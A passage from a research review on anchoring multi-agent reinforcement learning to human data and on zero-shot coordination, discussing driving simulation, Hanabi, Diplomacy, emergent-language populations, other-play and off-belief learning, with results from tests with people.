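The 2024 study also trained anchored agents directly against replays. Cornelisse and Vinitsky emphasise that the self-play agents reached their destination more often in recorded traffic (76.3%, compared with 72.7% for the replay-trained agents). But the self-play agents also collided more often (14.7% compared with 11.4%). Training on the test partners was therefore safer, as it was again two years later.

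*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger anchor. Its reference model was trained on the full Waymo dataset and receives the whole scene as input, while the agent receives only its surroundings. The training penalised KL(π ‖ τ), the direction that the exponential formula covers, and the evaluation scored how closely the simulated traffic resembled the recordings. Plain self-play scored 0.710, self-play with a small 2024-style anchor 0.716, and SPACeR 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times slower.

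A weak anchor can still be useful. Chang and colleagues replaced the reference model with a much smaller one that scored 0.636 for realism, and the agents anchored to it still reached 0.732. They conclude that the anchor guides the agents loosely and that self-play corrects many of its faults. This fits the 2026 finding that an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human data can fail most of its own drives and still improve an agent. Chang and colleagues' result doesn't show that a little data is enough, because they varied the model's size and action vocabulary, not the number of recordings.

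The study also shows that the form of the penalty matters. One version rewarded the agent for actions that are likely under the anchor. It scored 0.69, no better than the 0.70 of agents with only the driving reward, while the KL penalty scored 0.73. The two are closely related, since −KL(π ‖ τ) equals the average log probability of the agent's actions under the anchor plus the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how varied its choices are. Without the entropy term, an agent does best by always taking the most common human action, and Chang and colleagues saw the variety of actions shrink.

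Their measure scores agents on how closely they match one recorded outcome, so legal and safe driving can lower the score. In one scene, an agent scored lower because it drove straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. No person drove alongside these agents or judged them.

### Hanabi, with people as partners

Hu and colleagues had people play with their agents, and they had far more human data: about 240,000 two-player games of Hanabi from an online platform. A network that imitated these games predicted 64% of human moves correctly. It became the anchor, and training then took three steps:

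1. The program improved the anchor's play by looking ahead, using the exponential formula with several penalty weights. A low weight gives stronger but less human play, so the resulting games represent people of different skill. A second network learned from these games and served as the human model.
2. The agent learned to play well with this fixed human model. It chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), which is also the most probable action under the exponential formula. The weight was 0.1, so a move that people make ten times less often than another had to be worth 0.23 points more.
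3. During real games, the agent looked ahead again, mainly to avoid blunders in situations that training had not covered.

The partner doesn't learn in the second step, so this step isn't strictly self-play. The penalty is meant to discourage the agent from exploiting this fixed partner, the way the 2017 negotiation agents exploited theirs.

In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each signed up to play one game with an expert, one with the anchored agent and one with a baseline, without knowing which was which. The baseline had learned, without any penalty, to play with a partner that simply imitated the same human games. The table gives average scores out of 25 and leaves out two complete newcomers.

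| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With the anchored agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The half-point difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error, and beginners and intermediate players scored slightly higher with the baseline. Overall, both agents did better with strangers than the human experts did, but experts paired with other experts did best. Experts share a small number of well-known hint systems, but few of their games were on the platform that supplied the data, so even 240,000 games can leave out the conventions of a particular group.

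Hu and colleagues then had experts play repeatedly with both agents. The experts scored 22.2 on average with the anchored agent and 21.2 with the baseline, and 32% and 23% of the games were perfect, respectively. With just over 110 games for each agent, neither difference is clearly significant (p = 0.097 and 0.058). The experts also knew which agent they were playing with and could get used to it, so the test did not measure how well the agents play with strangers.

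The experiments provide little evidence about the penalty itself, because the anchored agent also had a better human model and looked ahead during play, and the researchers lacked the resources to test the parts separately. They also did not include an agent without human data. The baseline averaged 23.2 with the imitation network it had trained with but 16.7 with the volunteers, so scores with a training partner may not carry over to people.

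### Diplomacy, with people as rivals and possible allies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Only one player can win outright, but players rarely get far without help. In the version without messages, they can still cooperate by ordering their armies to support other players' armies, so players can infer something about one another's intentions from each move.

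In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games of Diplomacy, then trained it further through self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, self-play made the network stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

Bakhtin and colleagues measured this drift by checking how often an agent's favourite move matched the move a person had made. The match got worse during training both for an agent that started with random weights and for one that started as an imitation of human players. Their own agent, Diplodocus, was penalised throughout self-play for moving away from a fixed human anchor, and it became much stronger while still predicting human moves well. Starting from human data was therefore not enough to prevent drift, just as a single phase of imitation had not been enough in the image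 game.

When Diplodocus plans a move, it assumes that the players differ in how closely they follow human habits, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1. It chooses its own move with the lowest of these weights, except on the first turn. The anchor therefore influences its play mostly through what it expects other players to do.

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. An average player would score one-seventh, or about 14%.

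| Agent | Human data in training | Average score with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty with higher weights | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty with a wider range of weights | 26% |
| Best reply to imitated players | Simulated human partners, no penalty | 23% |
| Plain self-play | None | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 points. The two Diplodocus agents are clearly better than plain self-play, but not clearly better than the agent that learned the best reply to imitated players. As in Hanabi, the evidence that human data helps is stronger than the evidence that the penalty is the best way to use it.

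The scores also reflect both cooperation and competition, since an agent can do well by finding allies or by anticipating and defeating its rivals. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with. This is more direct evidence of compatibility, but it comes from only three people.

### Little data or live people, but not both

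| Study | Human data for the anchor | Role of people in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | About 240,000 Hanabi games | Partners |
| Bakhtin and colleagues | Records of human Diplomacy games | Rivals and possible allies |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | 30 minutes of driving | None, recorded traffic only |
| Chang and colleagues | Full Waymo dataset | None, simulated and recorded traffic |
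| Cornelisse and colleagues | 10 minutes to 30 hours of driving | None, recorded and rule-based drivers |

None of these studies combined a small amount of human data with live partners, and only the 2026 driving study varied the amount. Its result may not carry over to games or language, which probably allow many more conventions than driving does. An anchor can favour the human convention only if the recorded examples provide some evidence of it. A direct test would fit anchors to 1%, 10% and 100% of the Hanabi games and have the same people play with all three resulting agents.

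## Does talking with many partners stop agents from forming a private language?

Talking with many partners makes a private language harder to start, but it doesn't stop a whole group from sharing one. Without human data, groups of agents can agree on most of their words and still use words that mean nothing to a person. In experiments, groups stayed closer to human language when the agents had learned from human data or practised with partners that had. Those experiments also gave the agents more training or slower-learning partners, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the number of partners.

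### Why more partners should help, and why they might not

The argument for many partners comes from human communities. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, point out that people talk with many others every day, and that a private language for each would be extremely inefficient.

Suppose a speaker talks equally often with n listeners and can't tell them apart. It discovers a shortcut that gains g points per round with the one listener that has picked it up and loses c points per round with each of the others. The shortcut pays only if

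g > (n − 1) × c

If g is 0.1 and c is 0.08, the shortcut pays with two listeners but not with three.

This calculation assumes that the other listeners never learn the shortcut. In a population that trains together they probably will, because a listener that learns it earns more reward. Each listener hears the speaker in only one round out of n, so learning takes longer, but afterwards the shortcut gains g with every listener. More partners therefore make a private convention harder to start, but not harder to keep once the whole group has learned it.

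A population can also succeed without agreeing on a shared vocabulary. Suppose the agents in the four-word game had eight words. One speaker could use "ba", "du", "ki" and "mo" for the four objects, while another used the four new words. A listener that learned all eight would understand both speakers perfectly, even though the speakers had no words in common.

### One questioner with three answerers

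Agarwal and colleagues tested the argument in a guessing game about photographs. The questioner sees only a caption, while the answerer sees the caption and the photograph. They exchange ten questions and answers in English, and after each exchange the questioner estimates a list of numbers that encodes the photograph's content. Both agents earn a reward equal to how much the estimate's error falls.

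The agents first imitated human conversations about roughly 80,000 photographs. The researchers then phased in the reward over ten passes through the data. At the start of this phase, the agents imitated people for nine of the ten exchanges and learned from the reward in the last one. The number of imitated exchanges then fell steadily to zero.

The researchers compared a single pair with two small communities, one with three answerers and one with three questioners. For each batch of photographs, the program picked one of the three at random, and training updated only the weights of the two agents in the conversation. The three started as copies of the same imitation-trained network, so any differences between them arose after that.

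Sixty-one people ranked the conversations from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), using 102 photographs. The researchers also had the answerer rank 100 candidate answers to each question and recorded the rank it gave the human answer. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Rank of the human answer, out of 100 | Question relevance | Answer relevance | Answer grammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
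| Imitation only | 5.3 | 1.97 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 7.1 | 3.57 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 5.5 | 2.20 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 5.6 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

The single pair came last by a wide margin on every human measure (p < 0.0001). Both communities did about as well as the imitation-only agents, so extra partners prevented most of the damage from reward training but did not clearly improve on imitation. The judges only read the conversations, so the study doesn't show whether people could use these agents as partners.

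Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the better language did not reduce task performance, but the evidence is weak. They measured how well the questioner's estimate picked out the right photograph from 40,000. Over the ten exchanges, the score fell for the imitation-only agents and stayed level for all the reward-trained ones. A level score means that the later questions and answers didn't help the questioner, so the agents had little task performance to lose.

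The better language could also be a result of fewer updates. All the reward-trained systems had the same training time, so each of the three answerers had about a third of the updates that a lone answerer had, and therefore less opportunity to drift. This can't be the whole explanation, because the single questioner in that community had the full number of updates and its questions still ranked much better than those from the single pair (2.20 compared with 3.57). But its partners each changed more slowly, which may have made a private agreement harder to reach. To separate the effect of fewer updates from that of more partners, researchers could train a single pair in which the answerer updates its weights in only one batch out of three.

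### Group size and learning speed

Most studies of population size start with randomly initialized networks and no human data. In *To Populate Is To Regulate*, Fitzgerald (2019) trained populations of two, six and ten agents, then paired a speaker and a listener from separate populations. She kept the parts of their networks that process pictures, reset the parts that handle messages, and had the pair learn to communicate again. Agents from the larger populations learned faster and scored higher than agents from a population of two, but agents from the population of six did better than those from the population of ten. These results were preliminary, averaged over four pairs for each size. They show that training with more partners can improve how agents process pictures, but they don't show that agents from separate populations share a code, because the parts that handle messages were reset.

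Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained much larger populations, with up to 100 agents. According to Galke and Raviv, larger populations brought no consistent advantage in how well the agents handled new objects or how easily others learned their languages. In human experiments, by contrast, larger groups usually develop more systematic languages.

In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub et al., 2022), agents played a game of reconstructing objects that had four properties, each with four possible values. When all the agents learned at the same speed, larger populations did no better than smaller ones on any of the paper's four measures: agreement between speakers, consistency of each speaker's wording, compositional structure and accuracy on new objects.

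Rita and colleagues then changed how fast the agents learned. After each game, an agent updated its weights with probability p, so an agent with a low p learned slowly. With two speakers and two listeners, the ratio of the speakers' p to the listeners' p mattered far more than either value alone. All four measures improved when the speakers learned much faster than the listeners and got worse when the listeners learned faster.

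A fast listener learns whatever messages each speaker uses, so once those messages distinguish the objects, there is no pressure on the speaker to change them, even if they are odd. A slow listener stays nearly the same while the speakers adjust, so each speaker moves toward the messages that the listener already interprets best. Two speakers with the same slow listener will therefore probably settle on similar messages. The frozen partners in earlier studies are the extreme case of a slow learner, although they had learned from human data.

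This supports the suspicion that slower partners explain part of the visual dialogue result, although Rita and colleagues used no human language and their listeners did not speak.

When Rita and colleagues gave every agent its own randomly chosen learning speed, larger populations did develop better languages. As populations grew from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each, the speakers came to agree almost completely, the measure of compositional structure rose by 22% on average, and results varied much less between runs. But even the largest populations scored below the best version with two speakers and two listeners whose speeds the researchers had tuned. A large mixed population makes a good combination of fast speakers and slow listeners more likely, but researchers can also choose that combination directly.

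According to Galke and Raviv, *Revisiting populations in multiagent communication* (Michel et al., 2023) joined a speaker and a listener into one agent and allowed each listener to learn only from its own speaker. A speaker therefore has to change its own messages to be understood by another agent's listener, which won't adapt to it. Under this rule, larger populations did create more compositional languages.

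### A thousand agents can agree without making sense to people

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. In each round, two agents see the same set of images, and the speaker sends one of 100 symbols to identify the target. Every agent takes both roles, using the same network weights for each. After each round, the listener learns to link the symbol to the target and to use that symbol when it is the speaker in the same situation, though this imitation counts only a fifth as much in training. The training uses no human language.

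The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If u agents out of N use a particular symbol, the probability that both chosen agents use it is

u (u − 1) / [N (N − 1)]

and adding this up over all the symbols gives the agreement score. For example, if eight agents out of ten say "ba" and two say "du", agreement is (56 + 2) / 90, or 64%.

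Population size made almost no difference to agreement. With an average of 100,000 rounds per agent, agreement was 91.2% among 10 agents, 91.6% among 100 and 92.0% among 1,000. Success fell slightly, from 99.0% to 95.9%, because new words took longer to spread through a larger group. The agents' design mattered much more, as the results for ten agents describing celebrity faces show.

| Agents | Success | Agreement |
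| --- | --- | --- |
| Both roles, with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Both roles, no imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Fixed roles, with imitation | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| Fixed roles, no imitation | 88.5% | 13.8% |

Agents with fixed roles behaved like the speakers in the eight-word example. On a dataset of everyday objects, they succeeded in 97.9% of rounds, but their agreement was only 1.6% because the listeners had learned a separate set of symbols for each speaker. A smaller vocabulary forces speakers to share symbols. With only ten symbols, agreement among fixed-role agents rose to about 80% on the celebrity faces, but ten symbols were too few for the task. Agents that took both roles didn't need a small vocabulary, because learning to understand a symbol also made them more likely to use it.

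A high success rate in a population therefore doesn't show that the agents share a language, or that people would understand it if they did. When Toquebiau and colleagues compared the agents' symbols with human descriptions of the faces, they found that each symbol stood for several features at once. Symbol 71 went with smiling, youth and blond hair, among other things, and symbol 93 with men, grey hair and older faces. The agents largely agreed on these meanings, but a person who saw "71" for the first time could not guess what it meant.

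Agreement among agents might still make their language easier for a person to learn. A new network needed about 10,000 rounds to understand a population trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 to understand one trained with imitation at full weight. No person tried to learn the language, and people may find such bundles of features harder to learn than networks do.

### Fifty agents, one student and a vote

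Agents that learn from the same human captions have English in common, while their private habits depend partly on their random starting weights. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* used this by training one new agent to copy each group of 50 agents. The agents in a group started from different random seeds and learned from the same captions on the same alternating schedule. They did not talk with one another during training, so the method does not rely on the pressure of communicating with many partners.

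Even with 10,000 captions, the 50 agents often made different predictions for the same image. Their performance with agents from other runs was also uneven, and they did slightly better with their own partners. Lowe and colleagues copied the agents into a "student", a process they call distillation. The student understood English captions clearly better than a single agent trained with alternating updates, whether the agents had learned from 1,000 captions or 10,000.

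Keeping all 50 agents and taking a majority vote worked better still. Lowe and colleagues did not investigate why, but it is probably because a vote cancels out errors that differ between agents. If 50 listeners each had a 70% chance of being right and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The benefit is smaller here because the agents learned from the same captions and so share many errors. The student has to fit what 50 networks learned into one network, and it probably copies them imperfectly on images it hasn't seen. The vote avoids that loss but requires keeping and running 50 networks.

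A vote can't recover a human convention that the agents have no evidence for. Suppose the agents in the four-word game have human examples of only "ba" and "du". All 50 will use those two words correctly, but about half will use "ki" for the star and half will use it for the cross, so the vote on "ki" is equally likely to pick either meaning. If the examples gave each agent even a 70% chance of choosing the human meaning, the vote would almost always pick it.

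The main experiment compares the population with a single imitation-only agent, so it also doesn't show how much self-play contributed to the population's advantage. Combining many networks often improves accuracy even when they have only imitated data. The fair comparison would be with a vote among 50 imitation-only listeners.

### Building a population from past agents

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, suspected that fixed populations lose their variety as the agents adapt to one another. They therefore built a population that grows during training and used it to train two further agents, a meta-speaker and a meta-listener. Meta-learning trains a network to adapt quickly to something new, in this case a new partner.

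In the image game, which again uses ten photographs, the agents have 5,000 human captions to learn from. The method works as follows:

1. A speaker and a listener imitate the captions.
2. The program adds a copy of each to a buffer, which is a store of past agents. The buffers hold up to 200 speakers and 200 listeners. Once they are full, the program keeps a random sample of all the agents so far.
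3. The meta-speaker trains with the listeners in the buffer and the meta-listener with the speakers, for 60 updates.
4. The newest speaker plays with the meta-listener, and the newest listener with the meta-speaker, for 80 self-play updates.
5. The newest speaker and listener return to the captions for 25 supervised updates.
6. The program adds the results to the buffers, and the cycle repeats from the third step until the meta-agents stop improving.
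7. The meta-speaker and meta-listener imitate the captions before the final test.

For the third step, the program calculates how one practice update with a given partner would change the meta-agent. It then measures how well the changed version would do with the same partner on other photographs. The meta-speaker's training minimises

Σ loss_L [ϑ − α ∇loss_L(ϑ)]

where the sum runs over the listeners L in the buffer, ϑ stands for the meta-speaker's weights, and α is the size of the practice update. The aim is to find weights from which a single update is enough to do well with any of the partners.

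The population is less varied than the word suggests because its speakers are all versions of one network. Each new speaker is the previous one after another round of training, and the buffer holds up to 200 of them. All of these speakers learned from human captions. The meta-agents start with random weights and, in the published algorithm, see no captions until the last step. Before that, they learn English only through partners trained on captions.

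### Better captions and tests with people

Gupta and colleagues compared the meta-speaker's messages with human captions. They also ran a second game in which the speaker had to express an English sentence in German. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three runs.

| Training | English captions | German sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Static population with meta-learning | 25.4 | 21.1 |
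| Seeded iterated learning | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Alternating updates, one pair | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Population with resets to imitation-trained agents | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Dynamic population with meta-learning | 29.3 | 25.2 |

The full method scored highest in both games, beating alternating updates by 3.2 points on captions. But a population that used no meta-learning and periodically replaced some of its agents with imitation-trained ones beat alternating updates by 2.3 points on the same game. The static population used meta-learning and scored lower than a single pair with alternating updates. Fresh contact with human language may therefore have contributed more than meta-learning.

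The scores should also be read with caution. In the German game, changing how the imitation-only network chose its words raised its BLEU score from 20.8 to 24.6 without further training, close to the full method's 25.2. In the two sample captions that Gupta and colleagues print, the population with resets got stuck repeating words, as in "bed and bed and bed", even though it scored well above alternating updates on average. Two samples are weak evidence, but they show why a word-overlap score can't replace tests with people.

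Forty-five students took part in those tests. In the image game, people listened to each method's speaker in 1,000 games and described photographs to its listener in 400. They didn't know which partner they had and never played the same agent twice in a row, so they had little chance to learn any agent's habits. The full method did better than every other training method in both roles, though not as well as pairs of people. It also did best in the German game, where each role had 100 test messages.

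These results are stronger evidence than BLEU, but the researchers filtered the human messages. They kept only descriptions that produced the same result with at least four out of five human listeners and met a threshold of 30 BLEU against the dataset's own caption. The BLEU threshold presumably removed descriptions with unusual wording, which would make the remaining ones easier for agents trained on that kind of caption. The filter applied to every method, so it probably affects the absolute scores more than the ranking. People who describe a picture in their own way might get worse results than the tests suggest.

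Gupta and colleagues also ran a cross-play test with five sets of meta-agents from different random seeds. With the dynamic population, the agents did almost as well with partners from other runs as with their own. With the static population, scores varied widely and the agents did clearly better with their own partners. Both methods used human captions, so access to English doesn't explain the difference, but members of the dynamic population kept returning to the captions as the population grew, which may have kept the separate runs closer to a shared language.

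### What the ablations leave unexplained

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out how much it contributes. Gupta and colleagues tried several in the image game:

- When new agents played with a random member of the buffer instead of a meta-agent, accuracy fell and training became less stable.
- When the meta-agents started again from random weights in every cycle, accuracy fell further.
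- When a KL penalty replaced the separate supervised blocks, with the imitation-trained speaker as the anchor, accuracy stayed close to that of the full method.
- Two simpler meta-learning algorithms did about as well as the original.

The result for the KL penalty suggests that the agents need some continuing pressure towards human language, but that its exact form matters little. Gupta and colleagues call their choice of alternating updates arbitrary. But the ablations measure only how well agents from the same run play together, which the results of Lazaridou and colleagues showed is a poor guide to how well people would understand them.

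Gupta and colleagues attribute the method's success to diversity. To support this, they paired the final meta-listener with the speakers stored at different points in training, and found that the gap in accuracy between its best and worst partners widened as the buffer grew. Accuracy alone can't show whether the speakers had developed different conventions or some were less skilled than others.

Extra training is another possible explanation. When the buffer is full, the meta-speaker's formula includes 200 partners in every update, so 60 updates involve 12,000 pairings, compared with 80 updates in the self-play block. Gupta and colleagues tuned each competing method separately, which makes the comparison fairer, but they do not report giving every method the same number of games.

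The effect of meta-learning is also hard to isolate. Removing the meta-agents changes both how the final agent learns and who the newest agents play with. Restarting the meta-agents every cycle discards most of their training, so the drop in accuracy could come from less practice. The static and dynamic populations differ both in variety and in how recently their members practised on human captions.

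To separate the effect of partner source from that of meta-learning, researchers could train four agents. Two would play with earlier versions of one network and two with networks from independent runs, and one agent in each pair would use meta-learning. All four would get the same captions and the same number of games, and the same people would then play with each of them.

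## Can agents coordinate with strangers without any human data?

Agents can coordinate with strangers without human data if the structure of the game makes some ways of playing safer than others. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained with the best methods that use no human data score nearly as well with agents from other training runs as with their own partners. But agents trained this way can't learn which word people use for which object, because a game with interchangeable words contains no information about it.

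Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a partner an agent has never practiced with. The methods below change the labels the agent sees during training or how it interprets its partner's actions.

### Other-play and the lever game

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is self-play with randomly changed labels. It needs a list Φ of the game's symmetries. Each symmetry φ relabels situations, observations and actions in a way that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, as swapping "ba" and "du" does in the four-word game. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), while other-play maximises

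average over all φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

with every relabelling equally likely. Training works as follows:

1. Before each game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player.
2. The players play the same game, but each one sees and acts on its own labels.
3. The program updates the policy according to the reward, as in ordinary self-play.

A convention that depends on particular labels now fails in most games, so training stops reinforcing it.

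In the lever game, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same one, they earn its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine 1.0 levers by chance, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

Other-play can relabel the nine 1.0 levers in any way, but the 0.9 lever always keeps its place because no other lever has the same payoff. Suppose an agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p. Its average reward under other-play is then

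0.9p² + (1 − p)² / 9

This is 0.11 when p is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when p is 1. In the experiment, other-play agents earned 0.9 with both their own partners and strangers, giving up 0.1 with their partners to gain almost 0.8 with strangers.

Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is the best training rule for designers who can't agree on labels in advance, provided that they all use it. The proof doesn't cover play with people, who don't use other-play. If the levers stood in a row, two people might both choose the leftmost one, an obvious choice that game theorists call a focal point. An other-play agent would still choose the 0.9 lever, because other-play excludes focal points that depend on labels. No people took part in the lever experiment.

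### Other-play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. The ranks are not interchangeable, because players have to build each colour from 1 to 5. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), separately trained agents scored only slightly more than zero when paired with each other.

Hu and colleagues added other-play to a strong self-play method and to a version of it that also learns to predict whether each card is playable. They trained twelve agents of each kind.

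| Training | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered scores with the training partner and improved cross-play in both comparisons. However, card prediction alone raised cross-play by about as much as other-play alone, so relabelling colours was not the only way to discourage private codes. Relabelling also left some private codes in place. An agent can't use "blue" to mean "play your fifth card" if its partner may see red instead, but it can use a hint of any colour to mean that, and one agent did.

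The researchers also tried training with several partners, the remedy from the previous section. Agents from two separate populations of four scored about 23.5 on average within a population and 20 between populations. But the two populations used colour hints differently, and scored well together only because they rarely gave them. Hu and colleagues found the agents hard to play with.

Each of the 20 board-game club members played one game with the other-play bot and one with the self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot, compared with 85% with the self-play bot. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004).

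Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also counted the points a team had when it lost its last life, whereas many Hanabi studies score such a game as zero. For comparison, they cite a hand-coded bot from 2017 that averaged about 15 with people. Pairs of people on one online platform average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Other-play was much better than the self-play bot, but not clearly better than the hand-coded bot, which was designed with people in mind.

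The cross-play gain may also depend on the training setup. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) added other-play to three self-play methods, and the average cross-play score fell each time. With the method that Hu and colleagues had used, it fell from 14.12 to 11.35. Two of the three drops are within the margin of error, and the third is just outside it. Yu and colleagues' self-play agents already coordinated far better with strangers than Hu and colleagues' had, so other-play had less to correct. Other-play may also need longer training, because the agents have to cope with changing labels. Yu and colleagues gave every method the same number of training rounds.

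### The same scores, but a clear preference

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a good score makes an agent a good partner. In the study, 29 people each played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, whose programmer had built in common human conventions. The players did not know which agent was which.

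The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand, thought it understood them better, and judged it the better Hanabi player.

The 10 less experienced players rated the two agents similarly, while the 19 experienced ones rated the other-play agent much lower than SmartBot. The three players who reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot. Another player said of the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

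Other-play assumes that the partner also trained for zero-shot coordination. But experienced human players have learned particular conventions from other people and expect a partner to follow them. An agent that makes a sound move for an unfamiliar reason can look careless to them.

The study does not show that the two agents are equally good, because a test with 29 people can miss a moderate difference in scores. Siu and colleagues also criticise the 2020 test for using only two decks, but Hu and colleagues report 20 per-deck comparisons.

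### Taking a partner's past actions at face value

Other-play removes only the private codes that depend on a listed symmetry. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) went further by controlling what an agent infers from its partner's actions. If a partner says that a card is green, the agent learns the card's colour. If the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the agent also learns that it can play the card. Off-belief learning first trains agents without this second kind of inference, then adds it gradually.

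The method starts with a policy π₀ that acts at random. To train the next policy, π₁, the agent assumes that all past actions came from π₀ but that all future actions will come from π₁. The value of an action a, when the player has seen the history h, is

Q(a | h) = average over s of [reward for a in s + later reward under π₁]

where s is a possible hidden situation, such as the cards in the player's own hand. The average weights each situation by how likely it would be if π₀ had produced the history. The agent then chooses actions with probabilities

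π₁(a | h) ∝ exp[Q(a | h) / T]

where a small positive number T makes the best action by far the most likely and gives equally good actions equal probability.

A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the hint's literal content, so π₁ relies only on facts. It still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on those facts later. The researchers call π₁ level 1 and train level 2 the same way, but with level 1 in the role of π₀. The level 2 agent therefore assumes its partner gave a hint because the information was useful. Higher levels repeat the process.

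Each starting policy leads to exactly one next policy. At the last move, the beliefs and rewards determine the value of every action. Those values determine the move before it, and so on back to the start. In self-play, by contrast, how each partner uses a hint depends on how the other uses it, so many conventions are consistent.

A small game shows the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob can guess, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or quit for half a point. Across ten runs, self-play agents learned to use the lamp, but some used "on" for the cat and others for the dog. When paired with agents from other runs, they won 10 points in about half the pairings and lost 10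 in the rest. A level 1 agent playing Bob learns nothing from the lamp, because Alice may have switched it on at random. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 points whichever runs the two agents come from.

Off-belief learning has a limitation in games where both players act at once. If the game has only one such move, there are no past actions to interpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Designers can put the moves in an artificial order, but the order they choose may change the result.

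### Results with a stand-in for human players

Hu and colleagues tested these agents with a human proxy, a network that imitates recorded games from an online platform. The agents were not trained on those games. The table also includes k-level reasoning, in which each new agent learns the best reply to the one before it (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*).

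| Training | With training partner | With agents from other runs | With the human proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level reasoning, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level reasoning, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
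| All levels together, plus a final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

The level 1 agents averaged almost 21 points without any conventions, and they did much better with the proxy than other-play agents did. They knew for certain the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. Most of the further gain with the proxy came at level 2, when agents began to assume that hints were meant to be useful.

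A high cross-play score does not reliably predict a high proxy score. Other-play agents scored 21.77 with partners trained separately with the same method, but only 8.55 with the proxy. Nearly all of them had settled on giving rank hints, which is a convention even though it breaks no colour symmetry. With a bot that preferred colour hints, they averaged 4.05 points, compared with 21.78 for level 4 agents.

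The proxy score may also exaggerate how badly other-play does with people, since an other-play bot averaged 15.75 with the club members, though the two tests used different agents and scored lost games differently. People can also adapt during a game, which a network that has only imitated other games may not do. *Off-Belief Learning* claims state-of-the-art "human-AI coordination results", but its tests used the proxy instead of people.

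### What people thought of off-belief agents

People later rated these agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of 241 people played four games with each of two Hanabi agents, drawn at random from a set of eight. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. People preferred these learned agents to rule-based ones, which answered a question from the 2021 study.

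Participants rated Other-play and SmartBot similarly this time. Many of them came from a university's general volunteer pool, so they may have had less experience with Hanabi. The less experienced players in 2021 had also rated the two similarly.

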